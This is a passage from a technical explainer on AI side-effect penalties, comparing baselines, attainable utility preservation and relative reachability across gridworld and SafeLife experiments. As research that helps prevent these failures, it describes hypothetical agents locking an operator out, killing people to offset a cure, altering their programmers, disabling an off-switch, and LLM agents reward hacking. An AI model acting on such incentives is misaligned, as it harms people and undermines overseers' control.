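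Relative reachability with γ = 1 and a penalty only for losses gives the rescue a deviation of 0, because the agent has lost nothing. Unreachability with γ = 1 also gives 0, because the agent can still reach the baseline state. Under either measure, the agent has no reason to put the vase back. A measure that penalizes all changes gives 7/10, for the seven states that the rescue made reachable. Taking the human's sushi has the same deviation. Because the measure doesn't take the task into account, a penalty that discourages the agent from taking the sushi also discourages it from saving the vase.

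Discounting brings the incentive back even when only losses count. Suppose the agent would need four steps to put the vase back and let it break. At γ = 0.99, unreachability is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 0.04, which adds up to about 0.7β over 18 steps. The agent has already collected its 50 points and loses nothing by breaking the vase, so even this much smaller penalty gives it a reason to do so. Krakovna and colleagues observed offsetting with discounted unreachability.

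The undiscounted, losses-only measure avoids offsetting because it doesn't penalize reversible changes. A robot with this penalty could leave every chair in the house out of place. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a penalty also meant to discourage reversible changes needs the stepwise inaction baseline.

It also matters that the agent can reverse the rescue. If the agent gave the vase to someone who locked it away, the agent could no longer reach the state with the broken vase, and its deviation would be 1/10 at every step. The agent therefore has a reason to prefer a rescue that leaves the vase within its reach.

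The starting-state baseline avoids offsetting on the conveyor belt too. The vase was whole at the start, and the deviation is 9/10 if it breaks and 2/10 if it is on the floor, the same as for the sushi. The penalty gives the agent a reason to keep the vase off the belt, which is also its task. But this baseline can cause offsetting when the task is to change something that would otherwise stay as it is. In a room where nothing else moves, an agent that earns a one-time reward for putting a cup on a shelf may then put the cup back on the table to reduce its penalty under either baseline.

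### Cancelled cures and empty houses

Taylor et al. (2016) raised this worry before the conveyor-belt example appeared. They imagined an AI system whose operator asks it to build a house with little impact on the world. Living in the house could affect the operator's career and the local economy for years, so the system might get a lower impact score by building the house and preventing the operator from entering it. They expected this to be a particular problem for large tasks such as curing cancer.

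Arbital's *Low impact*, an undated article from a website that explains AI alignment and other subjects, measures impact by the expected distance between the outcome of the AI's policy and the outcome of the AI doing nothing. In its account of the cancer cure, an AI penalized for this distance might try to keep the number of deaths per year the same as if it had done nothing, by killing as many people as the cure had saved.

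Arbital also mentions an AI that alters its own programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had never acted. This is interference in the ordinary sense, even though the baseline is inaction. The proofs above don't rule it out, because they apply to an agent without a task. Once an agent has built a house or cured a disease, people react, and their reactions depart further from the baseline. The agent can reduce its penalty by suppressing these reactions, as the builder does by locking the operator out.

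Undoing a change can become more harmful over time. Naiff and Goel point out that people may have made decisions based on a change the agent made long ago, so reversing it could hurt them badly. The inaction baseline still gives the agent a reason to reverse it.

If the agent can't undo a large effect, it may refuse to start the task. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an asteroid heading for Earth that a correctly aimed laser could deflect. A single low-impact AI would not help aim it, since saving the Earth is an enormous departure from what would otherwise have happened. They suggest having one AI supply the laser's horizontal coordinate and another supply the vertical one. Each measures its impact only in worlds where the other is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds, so a correct coordinate has little impact and both AIs can supply theirs. This works only if neither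 AI can find out that the other is running.

A more direct remedy is to exempt the consequences of success from the penalty. Taylor and her co-authors suggest using a causal model to find the effects that follow from achieving the goal, such as the operator having somewhere to live. They acknowledge that this doesn't quite match what people want. It would exempt the collapse of a badly designed house, since that follows from building it, but not spending money on materials, which is acceptable but doesn't follow from the finished house.

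Arbital raises a similar objection with an AI that has to paint all cars pink. If the AI succeeds, people will notice that their cars are pink. But if the paint consists of self-replicating machines, their spread over everything else is also a consequence of success. Telling acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones requires knowing what people value, which impact penalties were meant to avoid having to specify. Arbital suggests that an impact measure could still help by listing a plan's largest effects, so that the operators can decide which to allow.

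Armstrong and Levinstein propose changing the comparison world instead. Suppose people want stock-market advice that will make them rich, and they agree to announce in a year whether the advice was good. The penalty then compares two worlds in which they announce that it was good, one where the AI chose the stock and one where the choice was random and happened to succeed. People get rich in both, so making them poor again would not bring the world closer to the baseline. The method is safe only if success without the AI is not too unlikely. It doesn't work for the vase on the conveyor belt, because the vase always breaks if nobody touches it, which leaves no successful world without the AI to use as a baseline.

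## The stepwise inaction baseline and how it removes both incentives

The starting-state and inaction baselines both start from the moment the designer switches the agent on, so they may resemble the real world less the longer the agent works. Turner and colleagues reset the baseline at every step. Their stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would follow if the agent took a no-op in the current state, which includes the effects of its earlier actions.

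Naiff and Goel call the stepwise inaction baseline the "future inaction" baseline. Before acting, the agent compares two futures that are both still possible, while the inaction baseline is based on a past in which the agent never acted. In a 2020 post on baselines, Krakovna adds that the stepwise baseline has the technical advantage of being Markov, meaning that the previous state is enough to determine it. The inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed since the start, whereas standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the current state contains everything relevant.

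### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues introduced the baseline as part of attainable utility preservation, a method that applies the attainable utility measure to single actions. For each auxiliary goal i that the designer supplies, the Q-value Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued goal i as well as possible. Writing ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is

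Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The scaling term is the total the agent could attain after a no-op:

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

If R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty, the agent's full reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals, on which it could collect 10, 6 and 4 points after a no-op. A shortcut would damage a machine and change these values to 7, 6 and 5. The penalty before scaling is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 20, so with λ = 0.67 the robot loses 0.67 × 4/20, or about 0.13 points. The shortcut is worth taking only if it gains the robot more task reward than that.

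The scaling term lets the designer choose the units of the auxiliary rewards freely. Doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both the penalty and the scale, so their ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward does change the ratio, because the scale grows and the penalty doesn't. Turner and colleagues also suggest dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead, which removes the effect of added constants too.

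In this form, the method doesn't need a simulator. The agent can learn the Q-values by trial and error. After each action, it updates its estimates for every auxiliary goal and for the penalized task. Turner and colleagues prove that these estimates converge if there are finitely many states and the agent keeps exploring.

### Why neither incentive arises

If the agent's action is the no-op, the two Q-values in each pair are equal, so the penalty is 0. As with the inaction baseline, an agent without a task therefore can't do better than doing nothing, so it has no incentive to interfere.

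Doing nothing has no penalty even when a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time. An inaction baseline could penalize doing nothing here if chance events were drawn separately for the two outcomes being compared, but Q-values are already averages over chance events. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point if the vase survives, and the visitor is at the door. The goal's Q-value after a no-op is 0.9, so doing nothing has a penalty of |0.9 − 0.9| = 0, while locking the visitor out has a penalty of |1 − 0.9| = 0.1 before scaling. If the visitor does break the vase, the next comparison starts from a room with a broken vase, so the agent receives no penalty for the breakage. However, because the penalty compares averages, an action that replaced the visitor's 10% risk with an equal one would also have no penalty.

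The incentive to offset disappears because the agent receives the penalty for each effect only once. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a later version of their relative reachability paper, that with the stepwise baseline the penalty for a change comes at the same time as the reward for it. One step later, the safe vase is part of the baseline, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by breaking it.

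*Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018) gives a short proof of this for an earlier version of attainable utility preservation. The total penalty is a sum of absolute values, one for each action. Absolute values are never negative, so no later action can reduce the penalty the agent has already received.

### The conveyor belt again

Under the inaction baseline, with a reward of 50 points and a penalty of 2 points per step, the agent ended with 14 points if it kept the vase safe and 44 if it put the vase back.

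Now suppose the agent loses 2 points for any action that changes what happens to the vase, compared with a no-op at that step. Taking the vase off the belt is one such action, and putting it back is another. Walking around has no penalty, and there is no discounting. An agent that rescues the vase and then leaves it alone ends with 50 − 2 = 48 points, while an agent that rescues it and puts it back ends with 50 − 4 = 46.

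Raising the penalty now gives the agent more reason to keep the vase safe rather than put it back. At 3 points per change, the agent ends with 47 points if it keeps the vase safe and 44 if it puts it back, so the gap grows from 2 points to 3. The length of the episode no longer matters. The rescue is also worthwhile at any penalty below 50 points. Under the inaction baseline, keeping the vase safe for 18 steps was worthwhile only if the penalty was below about 2.8 points per step.

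However, the designer has to choose the penalty's weight again, because the stepwise baseline penalizes lasting damage much less. If the agent breaks a vase on the first step of a 20-step episode to save time, it loses 40 points under the inaction baseline, at 2 points per step, but only 2 under the stepwise baseline. But the inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to put off damage until late in the episode, when fewer penalized steps remain. Without discounting, the stepwise penalty is the same whenever the agent does the damage.

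### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline compares the world only one step after the action, which can let the agent break a vase without penalty. Take the simplified restaurant again, with a vase in place of the dish. The vase is safe on the floor until the agent puts it on the third of the four belt squares, from which it will fall and break two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is still whole and the agent could still take it off the belt. The agent can reach the same eight states as before, so the action's deviation under relative reachability with γ = 1 is 0. The agent then does nothing, which always has a deviation of 0, while the belt carries the vase to the end and it breaks.

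In an example from Krakovna's post, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing more, so a penalty that compares only the condition of the vase would miss the damage. Relative reachability and attainable utility can detect it, because if nobody can catch the vase, the agent loses the option of a whole vase as soon as it lets go. These measures mainly miss damage that the agent could still prevent but won't.

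Turner and colleagues found the same gap with an off-switch. In their example, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it does nothing at step 1, it can still disable the switch at step 2, so disabling it immediately hardly changes what the agent could attain. They calculate a penalty of 1 before scaling. Comparing with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their experiments' discount factor of γ = 0.996.

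An inaction rollout fixes this by simulating two futures over a longer stretch of time and comparing them at a later point. In the first, the agent takes the action and then does nothing. In the second, it does nothing from the beginning. The vase on the belt is broken in the first future and whole in the second, so the agent can reach one state instead of eight and the deviation is 7/10. In the off-switch example, the agent is still running in the first future and has shut down in the second.

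Rollouts don't bring back the incentive to interfere, because the two futures are identical if the action is a no-op. Without rollouts, a deviation measure that counted only lost options might not penalize putting the vase back on the conveyor belt, and the agent would then have no reason to prefer keeping it safe.

The drawback of rollouts is that the agent needs a model of its environment. Krakovna notes that a partial model is enough, since it only has to predict what a no-op does in each state. She also notes that rollouts don't prevent some delayed effects in tasks where the agent must set something in motion and later stop it.

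### One later moment or the whole future

The designer must also decide when to compare the two futures. In the experiments by Turner and colleagues, the agents that planned with a model simulated no-ops up to step 9 of the episode and compared the auxiliary Q-values there. Krakovna and colleagues object that comparing at a single moment is simple to compute but leaves out anything that happens afterwards. Naiff and Goel also list choosing a long enough window among the baseline's problems.

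Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all future steps. Let Vₓ(s) be the value of state s for some purpose x, such as the reachability of a particular state or the attainable reward for a particular goal. If sₖ is the state after k no-ops from s, the rollout value is

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ Vₓ(sₖ)

where k runs from 0 to infinity and the weights (1 − γ)γᵏ add up to 1. The deviation measure then compares rollout values in place of ordinary values. In a deterministic environment, the agent doesn't need to add up an infinite series, because the rollout value of each state follows from that of the next:

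RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ)Vₓ(s) + γRVₓ(I(s))

Here I(s) is the state after one no-op. (In the paper's version of this formula, 1 − γ multiplies both terms, which doesn't match the paper's own sum.) If nothing in the environment changes by itself, I(s) is s and the rollout value equals the ordinary value.

For the vase on the belt, let x be the option of having the vase on a particular floor square, with γ = 0.99 for the rollout and no discounting of reachability. Once the vase breaks, the option is gone, so the rollout value is 0. When the vase is on the last belt square, the agent could still take it off, so the value is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. One square earlier, it is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. If the agent had left the vase on the floor, the value would be 1, so the loss is about 0.98 for each of the seven options that disappear when the vase breaks. The average loss over all ten states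 is 0.69. A comparison at a single moment gives 0 before the vase breaks and 0.7 after.

The recursive formula gives later losses less weight. With γ = 0.99, a permanent loss that begins 100 steps after the action has 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a loss that begins after 500 steps has less than 1%. An agent can therefore reduce its penalty by choosing slower forms of damage, but the penalty shrinks only gradually as the delay grows. With a fixed horizon, delaying the damage by one step can reduce the penalty from its full size to zero.

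The methods also treat temporary effects differently. Suppose an action blocks a corridor from the second to the sixth step afterwards. A comparison at the ninth step gives no penalty because the corridor is clear again, while the recursive formula gives about 5% of the penalty for an immediate and permanent blockage. *Towards a New Impact Measure* suggested calculating the penalty both immediately after the action and at the end of the plan, and using the larger value. This would include effects that fade before the end, but only if they are visible immediately after the action.

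### Reducing a penalty in advance

When a penalty is computed with rollouts, it covers an action's predicted consequences, so an agent may gain by changing those consequences before it acts. Turner's 2018 post calls this ex ante offsetting. In the post's example, people would react to the agent's plan in a way that increases its penalty, and the agent can either accept the penalty or weaken the reaction beforehand.

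The house-building AI that Taylor and her co-authors imagined could reduce its total penalty by locking the operator out before finishing the house. Suppose that finishing the house would have a penalty of 10 points because the operator would then move in, but a penalty of only 2 if nobody could enter. Fitting a lock that the operator can't open has a penalty of 1 while the house is unfinished, because nobody is about to move in. By fitting the lock first, the AI loses 3 points instead of 10. The stepwise baseline therefore gives the AI a reason to keep the operator out from the beginning, though not to evict the operator later.

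Turner's remedy was to add a penalty for any action that doesn't make the task more achievable than a no-op would. Fitting the lock doesn't help to build the house, so the agent would incur the penalty. He noted that this works only if the actions are small enough, because a single large action could combine useful work with a step that weakens the reaction. He argued for the remedy informally and said he expected it to work.

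### The three baselines side by side

The table compares the three baselines on the sushi dish and the vase. It assumes discounted relative reachability as the deviation measure, with inaction rollouts for the stepwise baseline.

| Object | Baseline | Baseline state | What adds to the penalty | What the agent has reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi dish | Starting state | Dish on the first belt square | The eaten dish, at every step | Take the dish off the belt |
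| Sushi dish | Inaction | Dish moving along the belt, then eaten | Keeping the dish from the human, at every step | Leave the dish alone |
| Sushi dish | Stepwise inaction | Dish where it would be after a no-op in place of the last action | Taking the dish, once | Leave the dish alone |
| Vase | Starting state | Whole vase on the first belt square | The broken vase, at every step | Rescue the vase and keep it safe |
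| Vase | Inaction | Vase moving along the belt, then broken | The rescued vase, at every step | Rescue the vase, then put it back |
| Vase | Stepwise inaction | Vase on the belt until the rescue, safe on the floor afterwards | The rescue, once, and putting the vase back, once | Rescue the vase and leave it safe |

Turner and colleagues connect each baseline with an assumption about how the world comes to suit what people want. A designer who uses the starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged things well, as when someone has put a vase safely on a shelf. A designer who uses the inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way when the agent starts will turn out well if it leaves them alone. For example, the restaurant's belt will bring the human lunch, although the dish starts out far away.

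The stepwise baseline rests on the assumption that people and other processes around the agent keep adjusting to what it does. If a robot rescues a vase and the owner then puts flowers in it, the flowers are a further departure from the inaction baseline, in which the vase is broken. The stepwise baseline includes the flowers in the normal course of events, so the robot has no reason to remove them. Turner and colleagues meant to allow for the responses of people and other agents in this way. The assumption is weakest when nobody notices what the agent has changed or nobody can repair it, since the stepwise baseline still includes the change from the next step on.

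## What the gridworld experiments found

The arguments so far predict which baselines will lead an agent to interfere and which will lead it to undo its own work. Researchers tested these predictions in 2019 and 2020 by putting agents in small gridworlds. In each study, they judged the agent by a measure it never observed, so an agent could collect its full reward and still fail.

### Every baseline with every deviation measure

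The most systematic comparison is in the 2019 revision of the relative reachability paper. Krakovna and colleagues combined each of the three baselines with eight deviation measures, for 24 penalties in total. Two of the measures were unreachability with and without discounting. Four were versions of relative reachability, which differed in whether they used discounting and whether they penalized only losses or all changes. The last two were discounted versions of attainable utility. They left out the undiscounted versions because those had trouble converging.

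The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps a separate estimate of future reward for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. Over the first 9,000, the share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to zero, and in the last 1,000 the agent always took the action with the highest estimate. The agents estimated reachability from the moves they had made so far. The results are averages over 20 runs.

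Krakovna and colleagues scaled the hidden performance score so that 1 stands for the desired behavior and 0 for the undesired behavior, such as taking the sushi dish or breaking the vase. For each penalty in each gridworld, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the value that gave the highest hidden score over the last 100 episodes.

In the Sushi gridworld, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8. It sometimes took the dish by chance, probably because in this version it can reach the goal in the same number of steps either way. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. Every penalty with the inaction or stepwise baseline scored close to 1.

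With the vase on the conveyor belt, an agent without a penalty did well, scoring 0.98. The agent also did well with every penalty that used the starting-state or stepwise baseline. With the inaction baseline, five of the eight deviation measures led the agent to rescue the vase and then put it back on the belt.

The table gives the results that depended on the deviation measure. For these two gridworlds, every gridworld-baseline combination not in the table was a pass. In the gridworld with the box, the choice of baseline made no difference.

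| Deviation measure | Sushi, starting-state baseline | Belt vase, inaction baseline | Box, any baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all changes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Fail | Pass | Pass |
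| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Fail | Mixed | Pass |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all changes | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Unreachability passes on Sushi only because its penalty is at the maximum whatever the agent does, and it fails on the box for the same reason. The two undiscounted measures that pass on the belt vase don't penalize a reversible rescue. Krakovna and colleagues were surprised that the attainable utility measure that counts only losses avoided offsetting just some of the time, and they thought the agent had probably failed to converge.

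Relative reachability and attainable utility therefore passed everywhere with the stepwise baseline. With the inaction baseline, only undiscounted, losses-only relative reachability did.

The failures are stronger evidence than the passes because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, looking for one that produced the desired behavior. A score of 0 means that none did. This makes sense because even a tiny penalty can be enough to make the agent misbehave in these two gridworlds, where taking the dish adds no steps and putting the vase back loses no points.

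A pass means only that at least one value of β worked in that gridworld. Krakovna and colleagues tuned β separately for each gridworld, so a penalty that passed in all three may have needed three different values. With a very small β, the agent would behave much like an agent without a penalty, which already scored 0.8 on Sushi and 0.98 on the belt vase. The box is a harder test in this respect because an agent without a penalty scores 0 there.

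### Changing one part of the penalty at a time

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds, two of which, Offset and Interference, test the choice of baseline. In Offset, a vase moves right and disappears when it touches the east wall. The agent earns 1 point for moving down twice, which pushes the vase out of danger. In Interference, the gridworld with the pallet, the agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal cell.

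If the agent put the vase back or blocked the pallet, the hidden score fell by 2 points. An agent that only did its task therefore scored 1, and one that also did either of these things scored −1. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps.

Each trial used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The "model-free" agent learned everything by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000. The other agents with penalties used a perfect model of the gridworld to plan nine steps ahead. All the attainable utility agents had a penalty weight of 0.67 in every gridworld, so their passes don't depend on tuning the weight for each test.

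Turner and colleagues then ran an ablation study, changing one design choice at a time and observing what went wrong. The starting-state and inaction versions differ from the full method only in their baseline, so the baseline must cause any difference in behavior.

| Agent | Baseline | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Stepwise, with rollouts | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free version | Stepwise, without rollouts | Pass | Pass |
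| Losses-only version | Stepwise, with rollouts | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state version | Starting state | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction version | Inaction | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | None | Pass | Pass |

The agents trained with the inaction version of the penalty and with relative reachability both rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt. The agent trained with the starting-state version went out of its way to stop the pallet. The agent without a penalty neither put the vase back nor stopped the pallet, so the penalty caused the problem in both gridworlds.

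The penalties helped in two other gridworlds. The agent without a penalty pushed a crate into a corner in one and bumped into a pacing human in the other, while all six agents with penalties avoided both. In the fifth gridworld, which has an off-switch, only the full method and the inaction version passed. The length of the rollouts didn't affect the results if the rollouts were long enough to include the relevant events.

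These results agree with those of Krakovna and colleagues, although most of the agents in these tests planned with a model instead of learning by trial and error. The relative reachability agent that failed Offset used discounting and penalized only losses, and the same combination failed on the belt vase in Krakovna and colleagues' study. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five of their tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized all changes. Krakovna and colleagues tried that combination on Sushi and the belt vase, and it passed both.

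### Interference with and without a default policy

Both of these studies used penalties. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) instead tested the future-task reward, in its basic form and in the version that compares the agent with a default policy. In their Sushi gridworld, the agent has to follow a longer route to take the dish, so it loses a little task reward if it interferes.

They also chose β more realistically, trying eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and keeping the highest at which the agent still earned its full task reward. A designer who had never thought about the sushi could do the same. This method also makes the test severe, because a larger β gives the agent more to gain from interfering.

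The exact version of the method needs the distance between every pair of states, which takes too much memory in larger gridworlds, so Krakovna and colleagues also tested a small neural network that estimates how reachable a goal state is from the current state. Because the network's estimates are rougher, they set β at the highest value that left the agent with at least 90% of its task reward.

The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, with 10 runs for each exact agent and 50 for each neural one. In this study, the vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, not on a belt. In the last two gridworlds, the agent collects coins and may push two or three boxes into places where it can't retrieve them.

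| Auxiliary reward | Sushi dish taken | Vase broken | Box cornered | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no default policy, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, with default policy, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, no default policy, neural | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
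| Future tasks, with default policy, neural | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact agent without a default policy took the dish in every episode, and the one with a default policy never did, as expected from the proof about interference for a world without chance events. In the other gridworlds, adding the default policy did not change the number of side effects.

The neural agent with a default policy still took the dish in about one in twenty episodes, probably because the proof assumes exact values and the network's estimates contain errors. The neural agent without a default policy took the dish less often than the version that used exact values, so estimation errors may also weaken a bad incentive.

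Krakovna and colleagues did not test this method on the belt vase, but there is reason to think it would fail. Without chance events, the version with a default policy is equivalent to discounted, losses-only relative reachability with the inaction baseline, which scored 0 on the belt vase in 2019.

### What small worlds leave open

Krakovna and colleagues called their 2019 gridworlds simplistic and presented the results as a proof of concept. They put a dish or a vase on a belt because they had already worked out what a badly chosen baseline would make the agent do with it. If the agent takes the dish, the experiment confirms that the incentive exists and that an agent trained with an ordinary method will learn to act on it, but if the agent leaves the dish alone, the experiment rules out only that one form of interference. The researchers noted that there may be bad incentives they hadn't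 considered.

The experiments also don't measure how often the problem would occur in practice. An agent in a real restaurant would usually need time or effort to stop a customer from eating, and this might outweigh the reduction in its penalty. In the 2019 Sushi gridworld, the agent lost nothing by interfering. In the 2020 version, interfering put the agent at a slight disadvantage. The exact agent still interfered, but this was at the highest workable β.

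Most of the agents in the 2019 studies also had an exact model of what would happen if they did nothing. An agent that had to learn this could get it wrong. If an agent with the inaction baseline wrongly predicted that the belt would stand still when it did nothing, its baseline would have the dish on the first belt square forever. That is the same as the starting-state baseline, so the agent would again have an incentive to take the dish. The agents in the 2020 study started with an error of this kind, but they had 50,000 episodes to correct it.

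Outside the laboratory, designers would also have no hidden score for tuning β. If they could compute one for a real restaurant, they could use it as the reward and would not need a side-effect penalty.

The humans in these gridworlds don't respond to what the agent does. The one at the end of the belt eats whatever arrives, and the one in the pallet gridworld only waits. The experiments therefore don't test the stepwise baseline's assumption that people keep adjusting to the agent.

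### SafeLife, where the world changes by itself

SafeLife, with its growing and dying cells, comes closer to a world that the designer can't fully predict. Its benchmark levels are randomly generated grids of 26 by 26 cells. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds in marked places, or 1 point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns are there from the start and are easy to destroy. Yellow patterns come from the spawners.

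Wainwright and Eckersley measure side effects against inaction. When an episode ends after t steps, the program runs a copy of the level for t steps without the agent. The yellow cells would differ between any two runs, so instead of comparing the two versions once, the program continues both for another 1,000 steps and calculates how often each type of cell occupies each position.

It then computes the earth-mover distance between the two results, which is the least total work needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a cell by x squares counts as tanh(x/5), so moving it one square counts as 0.20 and five squares as 0.76. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1. Because of chance, the score for yellow cells is about 0.1 of its maximum even if the agent touches nothing.

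This score is for testing only. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that an agent trained on it would learn to satisfy the test rather than to avoid side effects in general. For training, they used a simple starting-state penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for every cell that departs from its initial value and gives that amount back if the cell is restored. The table shows average results for removing red cells in 100 levels with spawners, each of which every agent played ten times.

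| Penalty per changed cell | Share of task completed | Effect on green patterns | Effect on yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without a penalty, the agent hardly affected the yellow patterns. With a penalty of 0.5, it did almost as much of its task but destroyed most of the patterns to bring the level closer to its starting state. Interference therefore also occurred in a much larger world with random events, where the agent learned with a neural network. With the largest penalty, the agent did almost nothing.

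The effect was much weaker when the task was to add cells. The yellow score stayed at about 0.1 up to a penalty of 1.0 and rose to 0.27 at 1.5. An agent that has learned to remove red cells may find it easier to remove yellow ones too, though Wainwright and Eckersley did not test this explanation.

SafeLife is a poor test of offsetting because an agent that undoes its own work loses the points it earned. In the conveyor-belt vase experiment, by contrast, the agent kept its 50 points after undoing its work. The starting-state penalty in the SafeLife experiments also ignored the cells that belonged to the agent's goals.

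*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, comparing each action with a no-op at the same step. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the 2019 gridworlds, so the agent could not keep a table of values. Thirty random goals would also have been too hard to learn. Instead, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a network to compress what it had seen into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward.

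When the task was to add cells in levels with spawners, the agent with attainable utility preservation earned 111% as much reward as an agent without a penalty and caused 39% as many side effects. An agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. In the three tasks without spawners, the starting-state penalty kept side effects low, though the agent earned less reward. In two of those tasks, it caused fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation did.

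This pattern fits the theory, since a starting-state baseline should work when only the agent changes things. But the two penalties measure deviation differently, one by counting changed cells and the other by attainable reward, so the baseline may not account for the whole difference. Turner and colleagues also scored only the green cells, so their results don't show whether either agent stopped the spawners from producing yellow ones. They didn't measure offsetting separately.

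### Conveyor belts and language models since 2025

The belt vase also appears in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025), which addresses a different problem. The paper turns written specifications into reward monitors, small automata that track an episode and reward the agent according to how well it meets the specification. Some monitors give only a yes-or-no result, while others also reward partial success.

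For the belt vase, the specification requires the agent to take the vase off the belt and never let it break. If the vase breaks, the monitor stops giving the agent reward for the rest of the episode. In the version that rewards partial success, part of the reward depends on whether the vase is off the belt now, not on whether the agent has ever taken it off. An agent that put the vase back would lose reward, so it has no incentive to offset. This works only because someone specified what should happen to the vase.

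Averaged over 500 runs of 2,000 training episodes, task completion was 61% with the gridworld's original reward, 27% with the yes-or-no monitor and 29% with the monitor that rewards partial success. The task is hard to learn because the agent can save the vase only in the first four or five steps. Adalat and Belardinelli didn't use a side-effect penalty, and their figures don't measure offsetting because they don't separate vases the agent never rescued from those it put back.

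*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in five gridworlds, including the one with the box. Each model planned a sequence of moves and then learned only which steps had been dangerous, not why. After every three episodes, it rewrote its own list of rules.

After three such rounds, the median hidden score with the box was 43 for both models, the score for the safe route. When Gallego withheld the warnings and let the models reflect on their reward alone, both scored 35, the score for pushing the box into the corner. Each result comes from only three random seeds. The warnings were based on the hidden score, so the method needs someone who can recognize a dangerous action when it happens. None of the five gridworlds tests whether a model stops a process unrelated to its task or undoes its own work to get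 closer to a baseline.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B on text versions of the safety gridworlds, without any training. The prompt showed each model the grid and the available actions but did not describe the goal or the reward. In one gridworld, a boat race, an agent can collect reward without going round the track. In one example, a model wrote in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth, and kept doing so.

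Neither of the 2026 studies gave a model a side-effect penalty, so they don't show whether a language model trained with such a penalty would take the dish or put the vase back.

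## When undoing an effect is the right thing to do

Relative reachability and attainable utility caused neither interference nor offsetting in the 2019 gridworlds when used with the stepwise baseline, but those gridworlds contained no effect that the agent ought to undo. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues described a case in which an agent should reverse one of its own actions but the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to. They recommended going back to the inaction baseline. Krakovna told AXRP in 2021 that the vase on the conveyor belt still illustrated an important concept, but that she had since updated her view.

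### The open door

An agent at home has to go to the store. It must open the door to leave, and the wind will then knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it.

Krakovna and colleagues describe this with six states. The agent starts at the house (x_H), where a no-op changes nothing. Opening the door takes it outside, with the vase still whole (x_OV). If it then does nothing, the wind breaks the vase (x_OB), and its next move takes it to the store with a broken vase at home (x_SB). If it instead closes the door, the vase is safe (x_CV), and its next move takes it to the store with the vase whole (x_SV). Both routes take three steps, so the agent loses no time by closing the door.

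Suppose that reaching the store earns 50 points and that only the vase counts towards the penalty. The agent loses 10 points at any step where the vase is in worse condition than in the comparison world. Under an all-changes measure, it also loses 10 points at any step where the vase is in better condition. The stepwise baseline uses inaction rollouts, so it compares what would happen to the vase if the agent did nothing more.

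| Action | Stepwise, losses only | Stepwise, all changes | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door (x_H to x_OV) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Leave it open (x_OV to x_OB) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Walk to the store (x_OB to x_SB) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total if the door stays open** | **10** | **10** | **20** |
| Open the door (x_H to x_OV) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Close it (x_OV to x_CV) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
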